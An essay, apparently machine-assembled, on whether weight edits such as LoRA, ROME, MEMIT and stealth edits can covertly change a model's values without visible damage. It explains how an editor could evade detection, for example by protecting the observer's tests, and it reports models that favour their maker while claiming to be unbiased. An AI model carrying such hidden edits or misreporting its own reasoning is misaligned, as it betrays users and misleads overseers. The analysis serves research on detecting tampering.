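# Can targeted weight edits change a network's values without visible collateral damage?

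## What is being asked: values, weight edits and visible damage

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the network's weights. Training sets these weights, usually billions of them, and no engineer assigns any one of them a function. The model's French grammar, its long division and its tendency to tell a customer that a rival's printer is cheaper all depend on the same set of weights.

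A weight edit is a deliberate change to a network's weights, its stored numbers, whether the editor computes it by formula, makes it by hand or gets it through further training. Anyone who holds the weights can make one. Because a network's values share weights with everything else it does, an edit aimed at its values might also break something else. The self-revealing claim is that any edit to a network's values causes collateral damage that an observer would notice. If this is true, ordinary quality checks would catch tampering; otherwise, an assistant could favour someone other than its user and still pass every test of its abilities.

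### Inside the network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a now common picture of what happens on the way. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth the stream therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write this as

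$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$'s attention part adds, carrying information from one token to another, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what its multi-layer perceptron adds, transforming each token's vector separately. The numbers the network computes as it runs, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed until someone alters them. An edit to layer 10 changes what that layer adds, and so changes the sum that every later layer receives.

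The most common way to alter a finished network is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the low-rank adapter, which trains far fewer numbers. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. $B$ has very few columns, and $A$ has equally few rows. With one column and one row on a square matrix of width 12,288, training adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of about 151 million. Hu and colleagues found that one or two of each can be enough at that width.

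When training ends, the editor can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard the adapter. The merged matrix has the same size and runs at the same speed as the original, so someone who receives only the merged weights won't find a separate adapter. But nearly every entry in the matrix may have changed slightly. A "small edit" can mean that few numbers changed or that many numbers changed in a simple pattern, and these leave quite different traces in the weights.

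Some methods calculate the weight changes directly, without training. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the safety risks of model editing, describes one that needs a single example and alters at most 1 per cent of the weights.

### What counts as a value

Here, a network's values are the priorities that govern its choices across many situations, as measured by its behaviour. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, uses a similarly narrow definition, the priorities a model applies when competing considerations point to different choices. For example, a community group might have promised a workshop for four people but be able to run another for seven instead. Two networks can agree on every fact of that case and still recommend different choices.

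Researchers can measure such priorities by changing one detail that should not matter. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had a user mention a possible investment in an AI company and then ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. They varied only the company's name. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias either way, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Any one forecast might be sincere, so detecting the bias requires comparing many answers across the two versions of the question. Betley and colleagues do not assume that a model that favours its maker in one context does so in all of them.

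Suppose someone edits the weights of an assistant that helps people choose office equipment, so that it favours one company's products over its users' interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which discusses developers who profit from keeping users engaged, treats a conflict of interest as a breach of loyalty whether or not harm follows. By the same reasoning, the edited assistant is disloyal even if the products it recommends are decent.

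The editor might want to change any of several things. The narrowest is one moral judgement, such as whether a salesperson may hide a commission, so that the network answers yes where it used to answer no. Another is one behaviour, such as refusal, so that an assistant that declined to write fake customer reviews now writes them. A broader target is a priority, so that the company's profit counts for more when it conflicts with the buyer's budget, but the advice stays the same when the two agree. The broadest is a general disposition, so that the assistant favours the company in whatever it does, including when it summarises news about the company or rates a competitor's software.

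Priorities and dispositions are values in the sense just given. A flipped verdict or a lost refusal might reflect changed values or only a changed output, so evidence that one can remove refusal cleanly does not settle whether one can change a disposition cleanly.

Test questions have to be chosen carefully to distinguish a network whose priorities have changed from one that has stopped weighing its options. In one of Ji's experiments on very small networks, the edit copied the weights behind the question "which option helps more people?" into the slot for "which option should the group choose?" The networks then picked the larger group in every conflict, which is consistent with a new priority, but they also broke every promise where the alternative helped only one or two more people. A network that gave promises a little less weight might have kept them. An assistant that names the company's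 printer in reply to every question has also stopped weighing its options.

### Target change, spread and damage

The target change is the change in behaviour that the editor wanted. Spread is the same kind of change appearing in situations beyond those the edit targeted. Collateral damage is unwanted change in abilities or behaviour other than the target.

Suppose the editor fine-tunes the office assistant on questions about printers, and the effect spreads, so that the assistant starts to push the company's laptops too. This spread is damage if the editor wanted a bias confined to printers. But an editor who wanted a general disposition was relying on spread, since nobody can write training examples for every situation, and would take the laptops as a sign that the edit worked. Spread alone therefore does not show that an edit failed. If the assistant also gets worse at converting currencies,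 that is damage in either case.

*Tree-Ising* (2026), a paper on repairing faults in language models, puts the distinction into a formula. For an edit $\Delta$ to one layer's weights, *Tree-Ising* defines

$$\mathrm{dose}(\Delta) = u^{\top}\Delta\,\mu_R, \qquad \mathrm{coll}(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_{t\in P}\,\lVert \Delta\, a(t)\rVert^2$$

The dose is how far the edit moves the layer's output along a chosen direction $u$ when the input is $\mu_R$, the average input on the text to repair. The collateral is the average squared change in the layer's output over a set $P$ of protected tokens, where $a(t)$ is the layer's input at token $t$. A search then looks for an edit that gives the wanted dose with little collateral and few changed weights.

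This formula does not penalize damage outside $P$. That gap should worry an honest repairer, and a dishonest editor who knows which tests an observer will run can exploit it by putting those tests into $P$.

A user who compares prices and catches the assistant pushing overpriced printers has found the target change, and finding it requires no theory about damage. Under the self-revealing claim, some other fault will also show up. That would be more useful, because an observer could catch the edit without knowing which company or value to ask about.

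### Where damage could be visible

Tests of ability are the obvious way to look for collateral damage. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks its edits partly by measuring how well the network still predicts encyclopaedia text and how it scores on standard question sets. Anyone who can query the model can easily run many such tests, but the scores are noisy, so a drop of a point or two may mean nothing.

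Damage might instead turn up in unrelated behaviour, such as tone, honesty on other subjects, or which requests the assistant declines. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* includes a sensitive check for this, comparing the probabilities of every possible next token on random passages before and after the edit. The check catches shifts too slight to alter a benchmark answer, but it requires the unedited network. Without that network, an observer must judge from the edited one alone whether its behaviour is odd. Youssef and colleagues report that when researchers edited one gender-biased sentence into Meta's Llama 3, its answers became more biased in most of the other categories tested, including race and religion. This wider change counts as damage if the editor wanted to add only that sentence, but not if the aim was a prejudiced model.

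An observer who has the model file can also examine the weights and activations. This could reveal traces of an edit even when behaviour looks normal because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. However, finding an internal direction that controls a behaviour such as refusal does not rule out that the network also represents refusal elsewhere.

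Betley and colleagues give good reason not to rely on the assistant's own account of whether it favours the company. In the bubble experiment, Claude's written reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it affected the estimate. In another test, the user told models that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and the models then estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Claude models often revised their estimates until the figures fell on the side that would send the money, while stating throughout that the estimate was unbiased. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider research that models can sometimes report on their own internals under favourable conditions, but not reliably. A weight edit adds a further difficulty, because the edited weights also produce the report.

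### When a hash is enough

Detection is easy in one situation, when the observer has a reference copy, meaning a trusted version of the weights from before any suspected edit, or just the digest of one. A digest is a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. According to the Secure Hash Standard from NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the data will almost certainly give a different digest. Comparing digests therefore shows whether the weights changed, however subtle the edit and however well the model behaves.

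A hash mismatch doesn't show what changed, because converting the weights to a different number format alters the digest just as turning the assistant into a salesman does. The comparison is also often unavailable or useless. Youssef and colleagues describe a model on a public sharing platform whose uploader advertises it as a known network fine-tuned to summarise news. Its weights should differ from the original's, so a mismatch is expected, and the platforms do not verify that the advertised training accounts for the whole difference. An employee of the developer could make the edit before anyone computes the first digest, in which case the reference digest would come from the tampered version. Someone who reaches the office assistant only through a website has no file to hash. The self-revealing claim matters in these cases, and also whenever an observer knows that the weights changed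 and wants to know what the change did.

### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that every edit to a network's values causes noticeable damage. The weak form is that most practicable edits do, meaning edits that a real editor could find and have the resources to make.

The intuition behind both is that concepts in a network have to share space, so if the directions that carry them overlap, pushing on one should disturb others. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer has far more neurons than there are dimensions in the residual stream, through which the neurons communicate. Halfway up a 50-layer network, the neurons below outnumber those dimensions by about a hundred to one. Experience with editing gives the intuition some support. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) finds that a stronger edit changes behaviour more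 but also increases perplexity more, meaning the model gets worse at predicting text. Youssef and colleagues cite work in which one factual edit made a model collapse, although later versions of the method avoided this.

One argument against the strong form needs no editing experiments. The Claude models that tilted towards Anthropic are highly capable, and Anthropic rated them honest overall in its own test reports. As far as anyone has reported, no one tampered with them to produce the tilt. So a network can have a priority of this kind and still work well, which means that any damage must come from how an editor changes the weights, not from the new priority itself. In principle, an editor could avoid damage by replacing one healthy set of weights with another. Ji did something close to this with classifiers of 322 parameters. Moving a promise-keeping network's weights towards those of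 a twin trained to favour larger groups eventually switched every tested conflict, with no loss on any control question. A one-step gradient edit of the same size also switched every conflict, but the network's accuracy at identifying which option kept the promise fell from 100 to 39 per cent.

A defender of the strong form could object that training a twin is hardly tampering and would be very expensive for a large model. These are fair points, but they support only the weak form, which is partly a claim about cost.

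The weak form is harder to judge. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions may leave room for a change that affects little else. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) altered 3,072 weights in a small language model and more than doubled how closely its answers to one type of mathematics problem matched the reference wording, while random edits of the same size did almost nothing. On another type of problem, the share of correct solutions fell from 88 to 84 per cent, but the random edits scored between 82 and 90, so an observer could not have identified the drop as damage. However, this edit changed wording, which is far from changing values. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* comes closer to changing values. Its edit got a version of Llama to give non-sexist answers 82.5 per cent of the time when instructed to be sexist, with perplexity held to at most 1.15 times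 its original level. Whether a rise of up to 15 per cent in perplexity is noticeable depends on who the observer is and whether they can compare the edited model with the original.

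## How shared representations spread an edit, and how far

The self-revealing claim depends on concepts being so close together inside a network that changing one disturbs the rest. This is partly true, but how much it disturbs them depends on geometry, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it is easier to change one concept without disturbing the others much than everyday intuition suggests.

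### More concepts than dimensions

Neural networks use distributed representations, in which each concept uses many units (the separate numbers in a layer's activations) and each unit helps represent many concepts. Two concepts can share units without interfering, because interference depends on the angle between their directions. A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. Suppose a layer has only two units and represents "printer" as (1, 1) and "invoice" as (1, −1). Both concepts use both units, but their vectors are perpendicular, so a later layer can read one without picking up any of the other.

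A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than $d$ concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to pass five artificial features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap causes little error when the overlapping features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step at the network's output could filter out small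 errors.

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Adjacent corners of the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and non-adjacent corners have a cosine of −0.81. With overlaps that large, changing one feature would disturb the other four. But the pentagon has only two dimensions, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 4,096.

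### The effect of a rank-one edit

The simplest edit to analyse is a rank-one edit, which adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of one column vector $u$ and one row vector $v^{\top}$. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$(W + uv^{\top})x = Wx + u\,(v\cdot x)$$

The change in the output always points along $u$, and its size depends on how much $x$ overlaps with $v$. If $x$ and $v$ both have length 1, $v\cdot x$ is the cosine of the angle between them. An input exactly along $v$ gets the full change, while one perpendicular to $v$ gets none, even though the edit may have altered every number in $W$.

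How much an edit to one concept disturbs another depends on the cosine between their directions. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between a unit vector and any $d$ perpendicular axes sum to 1, so they average $1/d$. Two random directions therefore typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so an unrelated concept receives about 1.6 per cent of the full effect. A related concept with a cosine of 0.3 receives 30 per cent, roughly nineteen times as much.

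*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of both situations, with five concepts in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. An edit with $v$ along "rock" would change the outputs for "paper" and "scissors" half as much as the output for "rock", with the sign reversed, because the cosine of the 120-degree angle between them is −0.5. It would not change the outputs for "heads" and "tails".

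### How much overlap crowding forces

Real networks can't choose all their cosines freely, because they have to fit in more concepts than dimensions. The Welch bound gives the least overlap that this crowding allows. Among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$,

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

The proof uses the $n \times n$ matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. Because the vectors have only $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ of those eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/d$. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same total. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ remaining entries gives an average squared overlap of at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$. The largest squared overlap must be at least this average.

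The bound is 0.61 for five concepts in two dimensions and about 0.015 for 65,536 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, or sixteen concepts per dimension.

This is a minimum, and a badly arranged network could do much worse. But placing those 65,536 directions at random would do nearly as well. A typical pair would overlap by 1/64, and even the worst of the two billion or so pairs would overlap by only about 0.1.

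Measurements on real models are consistent with this. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's final matrix has one row for every token in its vocabulary, and the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$ as the models got wider. This suggests that most tokens barely interfere with each other, although an average over all pairs can hide larger overlaps between closely related tokens. In the paper's toy networks, rare features overlapped more than common ones. An edit to a seldom-used concept might therefore mostly disturb other seldom-used concepts, which ordinary tests rarely cover.

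So crowding alone forces very little interference in a wide network. If an edit spreads far, the more likely reason is that training placed some concepts close together.

### Overlap that training puts there

Training can favour overlapping representations because they improve the network's output. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of which words, out of 10,000, appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions. For example, "Christmas" is more likely to appear when "December" does, so the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. The directions for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order. Clusters of related words were clearest when the network had to compress its input into 200 dimensions. They weakened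 at 800 but reappeared when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does.

Ivanov and colleagues make a similar distinction between "incidental" interference, where a network reuses dimensions for subjects that rarely appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, and "structural" interference, where the shared space represents a real relationship. Both are a problem for an editor, but structural interference is also part of the network's competence. For example, an edit that moves "December" will tend to move "Christmas" too.

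Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured the overlap directly. They taught small language models artificial facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and then used ROME, a rank-one method, to rewrite one fact at a time. In one six-layer model, the average overlap with the edit's $v$ was 19.2 for facts about the same subject and 3.8 for facts that shared only the relation. The edits also did more damage to facts about the same subject. Depending on the model, edited models still gave the original answer to only 17 to 57 per cent of the other questions about the edited subject, but to at least 99 per cent of questions that shared only the relation.

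Edits to real models are more likely to change facts about other subjects, probably because two web browsers have more in common than two arbitrary symbols do. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, collected the layer inputs for 10,000 subjects and found the directions that most of them shared. They removed those directions from the part of the edit that recognises the subject, and confined the change in output to two directions. On Llama 3, the score for leaving facts about other subjects unchanged rose to 74.2 out of 100, from 31.0 with AlphaEdit, a strong earlier method based on null-space projection. The edits themselves succeeded slightly more often than before. So much of the spread had come from shared components that the edit didn't need to change, which makes spread a less reliable way to detect editing.

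### What the linear picture leaves out

The formula $u(v\cdot x)$ describes one layer's response, and the numbers above apply it to one concept at a time, but real text activates many concepts at once. If a hundred concepts unrelated to the edit are active at equal strength, and each overlaps with $v$ by about 1/64 with random sign, their combined overlap is typically ten times as large as a single one, because the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. This produces about 16 per cent of the edit's full effect.

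Nonlinear steps also affect how far an edit spreads. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit that subtracts 0.05 before this step will discard a stray disturbance of 0.016 and still pass on most of a disturbance of 0.3, which widens the gap between the edit's effects on unrelated and related concepts. But if a unit is already close to its threshold, a tiny disturbance may switch it on, and every later layer will then compute with the altered result.

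The effects can be large. In the 24-layer model that Takahashi and colleagues trained on their more realistic set of facts, the edit overlapped with same-subject facts only a quarter more, on average, than with same-relation facts. Yet the model kept just 17 per cent of its same-subject answers and nearly all the same-relation ones. Overlap correctly indicated which group of facts the edit would damage more, but was a poor guide to how severe the damage would be.

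### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what happens when an edit disturbs a whole learned structure. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three different circular orders. Each fact gives the entity one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of these orders. A two-layer transformer trained on chains of such facts recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the order, and could also combine facts in ways it had not seen. When the researchers plotted its activations, the entities formed rings.

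They then used ROME to make single facts false, moving the answer between one and four places from the correct one. To measure the distortion, they recorded the distances between the activations of every pair of entities before and after the edit, and computed

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}$$

where $D$ is the table of distances and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of zero means that every distance stayed the same.

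Moving an answer one place lowered recall by less than two percentage points on average. Moving it two places lowered recall by about 67 points and raised the distortion score roughly twelvefold. Recall fell just as much in the two circular orders that the edit did not involve. In other edits, which corrected facts the network had learned wrongly, distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). A heavier edit could cause both the distortion and the loss, so the correlation does not show whether one caused the other. Both also grew with the distance of the false answer, which Nishi and colleagues see as strong evidence of a causal link, though they do not claim proof.

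This small network has much less room to keep representations separate than a real model does. It represents each entity with 24 numbers, and random directions in 24 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.2, thirteen times as much as in 4,096 dimensions. The damage also depends on the editing method. When used to correct facts, ROME lowered recall of facts outside the edited order by about 22 points, while a later method, PMET, lowered it by two. When the edit inserted a false answer two places from the correct one, even PMET lowered recall by 43 points.

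The same thing happened, less severely, in full-sized models. The researchers gave Llama 3 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that the month eight months after January is August. As the error in these statements grew from one month to three, the ring of months in the model's activations lost its shape and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, showed the same distortion, but the researchers could not give it the reasoning test because the version they used was not trained to follow instructions.

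The Llama result is good evidence for the weak form of the self-revealing claim, since edits about months showed up on a test of general reasoning. But the effect took dozens of edits, all contradicting a calendar the model had otherwise learned well. In the artificial world, a single edit that moved an answer only one place did almost no harm.

### Edits that affect a single prompt

An editor may want no spread at all, for instance when correcting one known error. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) worked out how likely it is that an edit meant for one prompt will also respond to another. This probability depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's features, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary on real text. That number can be far smaller than the number of dimensions available, just as a curled wire occupies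 three-dimensional space but is itself one-dimensional.

They estimate it by taking pairs of prompts and checking how often a simple linear boundary fails to separate their activations. The rarer the failures, the higher the intrinsic dimension. If it is $k$, measured at a threshold suited to the edit, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt triggers the edit is at most

$$2^{-(1+k)/2}$$

If the intrinsic dimension were 20, at most about one prompt in 1,400 would trigger an edit by accident, and if it were 40, at most one in 1.5 million would. In the models Sutton and colleagues measured, the intrinsic dimension was usually well below the dimension of the space, and it peaked about halfway through the network. Their experiments covered Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, with 1,000 edits from each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, virtually none of the other prompts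 triggered an edit.

Some weight edits leave almost everything else unchanged. This doesn't refute the strong form of the self-revealing claim, which concerns values, because changing one answer doesn't change a priority. To change a priority, an edit has to take effect in thousands of differently worded situations, so it can't have the selectivity that kept the single-prompt edit contained.

### Are values more entangled than facts?

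All these experiments edited facts or single answers, so applying them to values takes some argument.

One reason to expect more entanglement is that values have many connections. Takahashi and colleagues compared artificial worlds in which links were spread evenly with worlds in which a few subjects had most of the links, as seems to be true of real knowledge. Editing a well-connected subject did much more damage in the uneven worlds. There, the rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the accuracy lost was between 0.82 and 0.94, against about 0.3 in the even worlds. A priority such as serving the user's interests affects recommendations, summaries, refusals and tone, so it looks much like a well-connected subject. People also write about honesty alongside trust and fraud, so the process that Prieto and colleagues describe should give these concepts overlapping directions.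 Even refusal, which is narrower than most priorities, may involve many parts. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which controlling refusal in a small Gemma model meant switching off 2,538 features, while "backup" features became active as others were switched off.

A language model is trained to predict text by both honest and dishonest people. An honest salesperson and a dishonest one use the same grammar and mostly the same facts about printers. It would be efficient for a network to store that knowledge once and represent the speaker's priorities separately. Researchers studying harmful fine-tuning have found persona directions, along which a model's general character varies, and this finding is at least compatible with such an arrangement. Facts also constrain one another more tightly than preferences do. The false claim that August comes eight months after January conflicts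 with the rest of the calendar, but a recommendation for the company's printer need not conflict with the assistant's other information about printers, unless a user asks which one is cheapest.

Both arguments could be right, because values might be entangled with one another but hardly at all with abilities. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the hand signs interfere with each other but not with the coin. If values work like that, an edit that makes the assistant favour the company could also make it evasive about refunds and unfair to rivals in its news summaries, without affecting its arithmetic. The editor might well welcome the unfair summaries. An observer would be more likely to notice the edit by asking about refunds than by testing the assistant's arithmetic.

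## Rank-one edits to facts: how they work and what they disturb

Researchers have edited facts far more often than values, so factual edits provide the fullest record of what a weight edit disturbs. The central method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Takahashi and colleagues and Nishi and colleagues used in the experiments described above. Meng, Bau and colleagues designed it to test whether a fact is stored in one identifiable part of a network (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Most later methods build on ROME, and some of the damage that once seemed inherent to editing has disappeared as the methods improved.

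### A weight matrix as a lookup table

The multi-layer perceptron in each transformer layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a table that maps each input vector, or key $k$, to an output vector, or value $Wk$. When a model reads "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" represents the subject, and the value holds the information the layer adds about it, such as a link to Seattle. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, their method, ROME, changes the value that $W$ returns for that key.

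The researchers chose the layer with an experiment called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements, and then again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its clean state. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring perceptron outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, which pointed to the perceptrons in the middle layers.

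The edit takes three steps, the first two of which leave the weights unchanged. ROME first computes the key $k_*$ by putting 50 short random passages in front of the subject's name, one at a time, and averaging the resulting keys. It then uses gradient descent to find the new value $v_*$, a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty discourages any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

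The last step finds a change $\Delta$ to the weights that makes $k_*$ return $v_*$ and disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If the other keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, and $C = KK^{\top}$ is their (uncentred) covariance, the squared disturbances add up to $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top})$. The smallest total comes from

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

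The best solution is a rank-one edit. Its column is the wanted change in the value, and its row is the key multiplied by $C^{-1}$, which turns it away from the directions most common among ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

A two-dimensional case shows the effect. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and the layer already handles two other keys, (3, 0) and (0, 1). Then $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The editor wants the key (1, 1) to return (1, 3), a change of (0, 2). Here $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1/9, 1) and the denominator is 10/9, so

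$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.2 & 1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns (1, 3) as intended. The output for (3, 0) moves by 0.6 and the output for (0, 1) by 1.8, for a total squared change of 3.6. A simpler edit with (1, 1) itself as the row direction would have moved them by 3 and 1, for a total of 10. Using the covariance therefore cuts the total by almost two-thirds, but it nearly doubles the change in the output for (0, 1). ROME protects the directions that typical text uses heavily at the expense of those it seldom uses.

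Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with rephrasings, which should also get the new answer, and questions about similar subjects, which should not. On GPT-2 XL, 100 per cent of single edits made the false answer more probable than the true one, and the same was true for 96.4 per cent of rephrasings. The true answer was more probable for 78.1 per cent of questions about similar subjects before editing and 75.4 per cent after, compared with 40.4 per cent after fine-tuning one layer on the same statements. However, 15 volunteers who compared samples of text found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from a more constrained kind of fine-tuning, a difference that did not appear in the automatic measures.

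### Thousands of edits and protected inputs

ROME rewrites one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands together. It no longer requires each new key to return its new value exactly, and minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs instead. If $K_1$ contains the new keys and $R$ the changes wanted in their values, the solution for one layer is

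$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ is the average covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. With a larger constant, the edit protects old associations better but writes the new ones less completely.

MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It computes the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that vector, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, and the algorithm recomputes the keys after each step. With 10,000 false facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9 per cent of cases, against 50.2 per cent when the researchers applied ROME 10,000 times in a row. Fine-tuning reached 99.4 per cent, but the resulting model could no longer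 generate usable text, so a high success rate does not show that a model still works.

Both methods weigh old associations against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off for a chosen set of inputs. They encode 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as keys, the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and look for directions that none of those keys uses, known as the null space. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ with eigenvalue zero span it. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$ removes from any edit the part that would respond to a protected key. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

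$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If an input's key is a weighted sum of protected keys, the layer's output for that input is exactly unchanged, however large the edit. If every token in a text meets this condition at every edited layer, the whole model processes the text exactly as before. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (3, 0) leaves only the second coordinate free, and the edit becomes (0, 2) times the row (0, 1). This edit makes the full change at (1, 1) and none at (3, 0), but it also makes the full change at (0, 1), which was not protected.

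In practice the protection is approximate. A hundred thousand keys in a space of far fewer dimensions will rarely leave any direction unused, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues of up to 0.01 as zero. The condition may also make values hard to edit. In the example, no projected edit could change the output for (1, 0), because (1, 0) is a multiple of a protected key. A priority that operates in ordinary conversation probably has keys much like those of ordinary text, so protecting ordinary text might prevent the intended change as well as the collateral damage.

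### When one edit broke a model

In early 2024 it appeared that a single ROME edit could badly damage a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of a model and measured perplexity on 50 sentences. A single edit pushed perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the worst GPT-J case it rose from 50 to 184,391. That edited model scored 52 per cent on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50, and zero on a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the original had scored 61. The edits that caused these collapses were unremarkable; one changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. Collapses made up less than half a per cent of the edits, which may be why they went unnoticed in earlier studies that reported averages.

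A mistake in the code largely explains how one false fact could wreck a whole model, so the collapse is weaker evidence for the self-revealing claim than it seemed. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and a second paper from Yang's group, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), reported the mistake at about the same time. The formula for $\Delta$ uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but in some places the released program used $k_o$, the key that the plain prompt produces with no random passage before it. The denominator thus became $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_o$, which can be close to zero when the two keys differ. In the two-dimensional example, a plain key of (1, −0.1) would shrink the denominator from 1.11 to 0.011 and make the edit a hundred times larger. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and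 0.04 for those that caused collapse.

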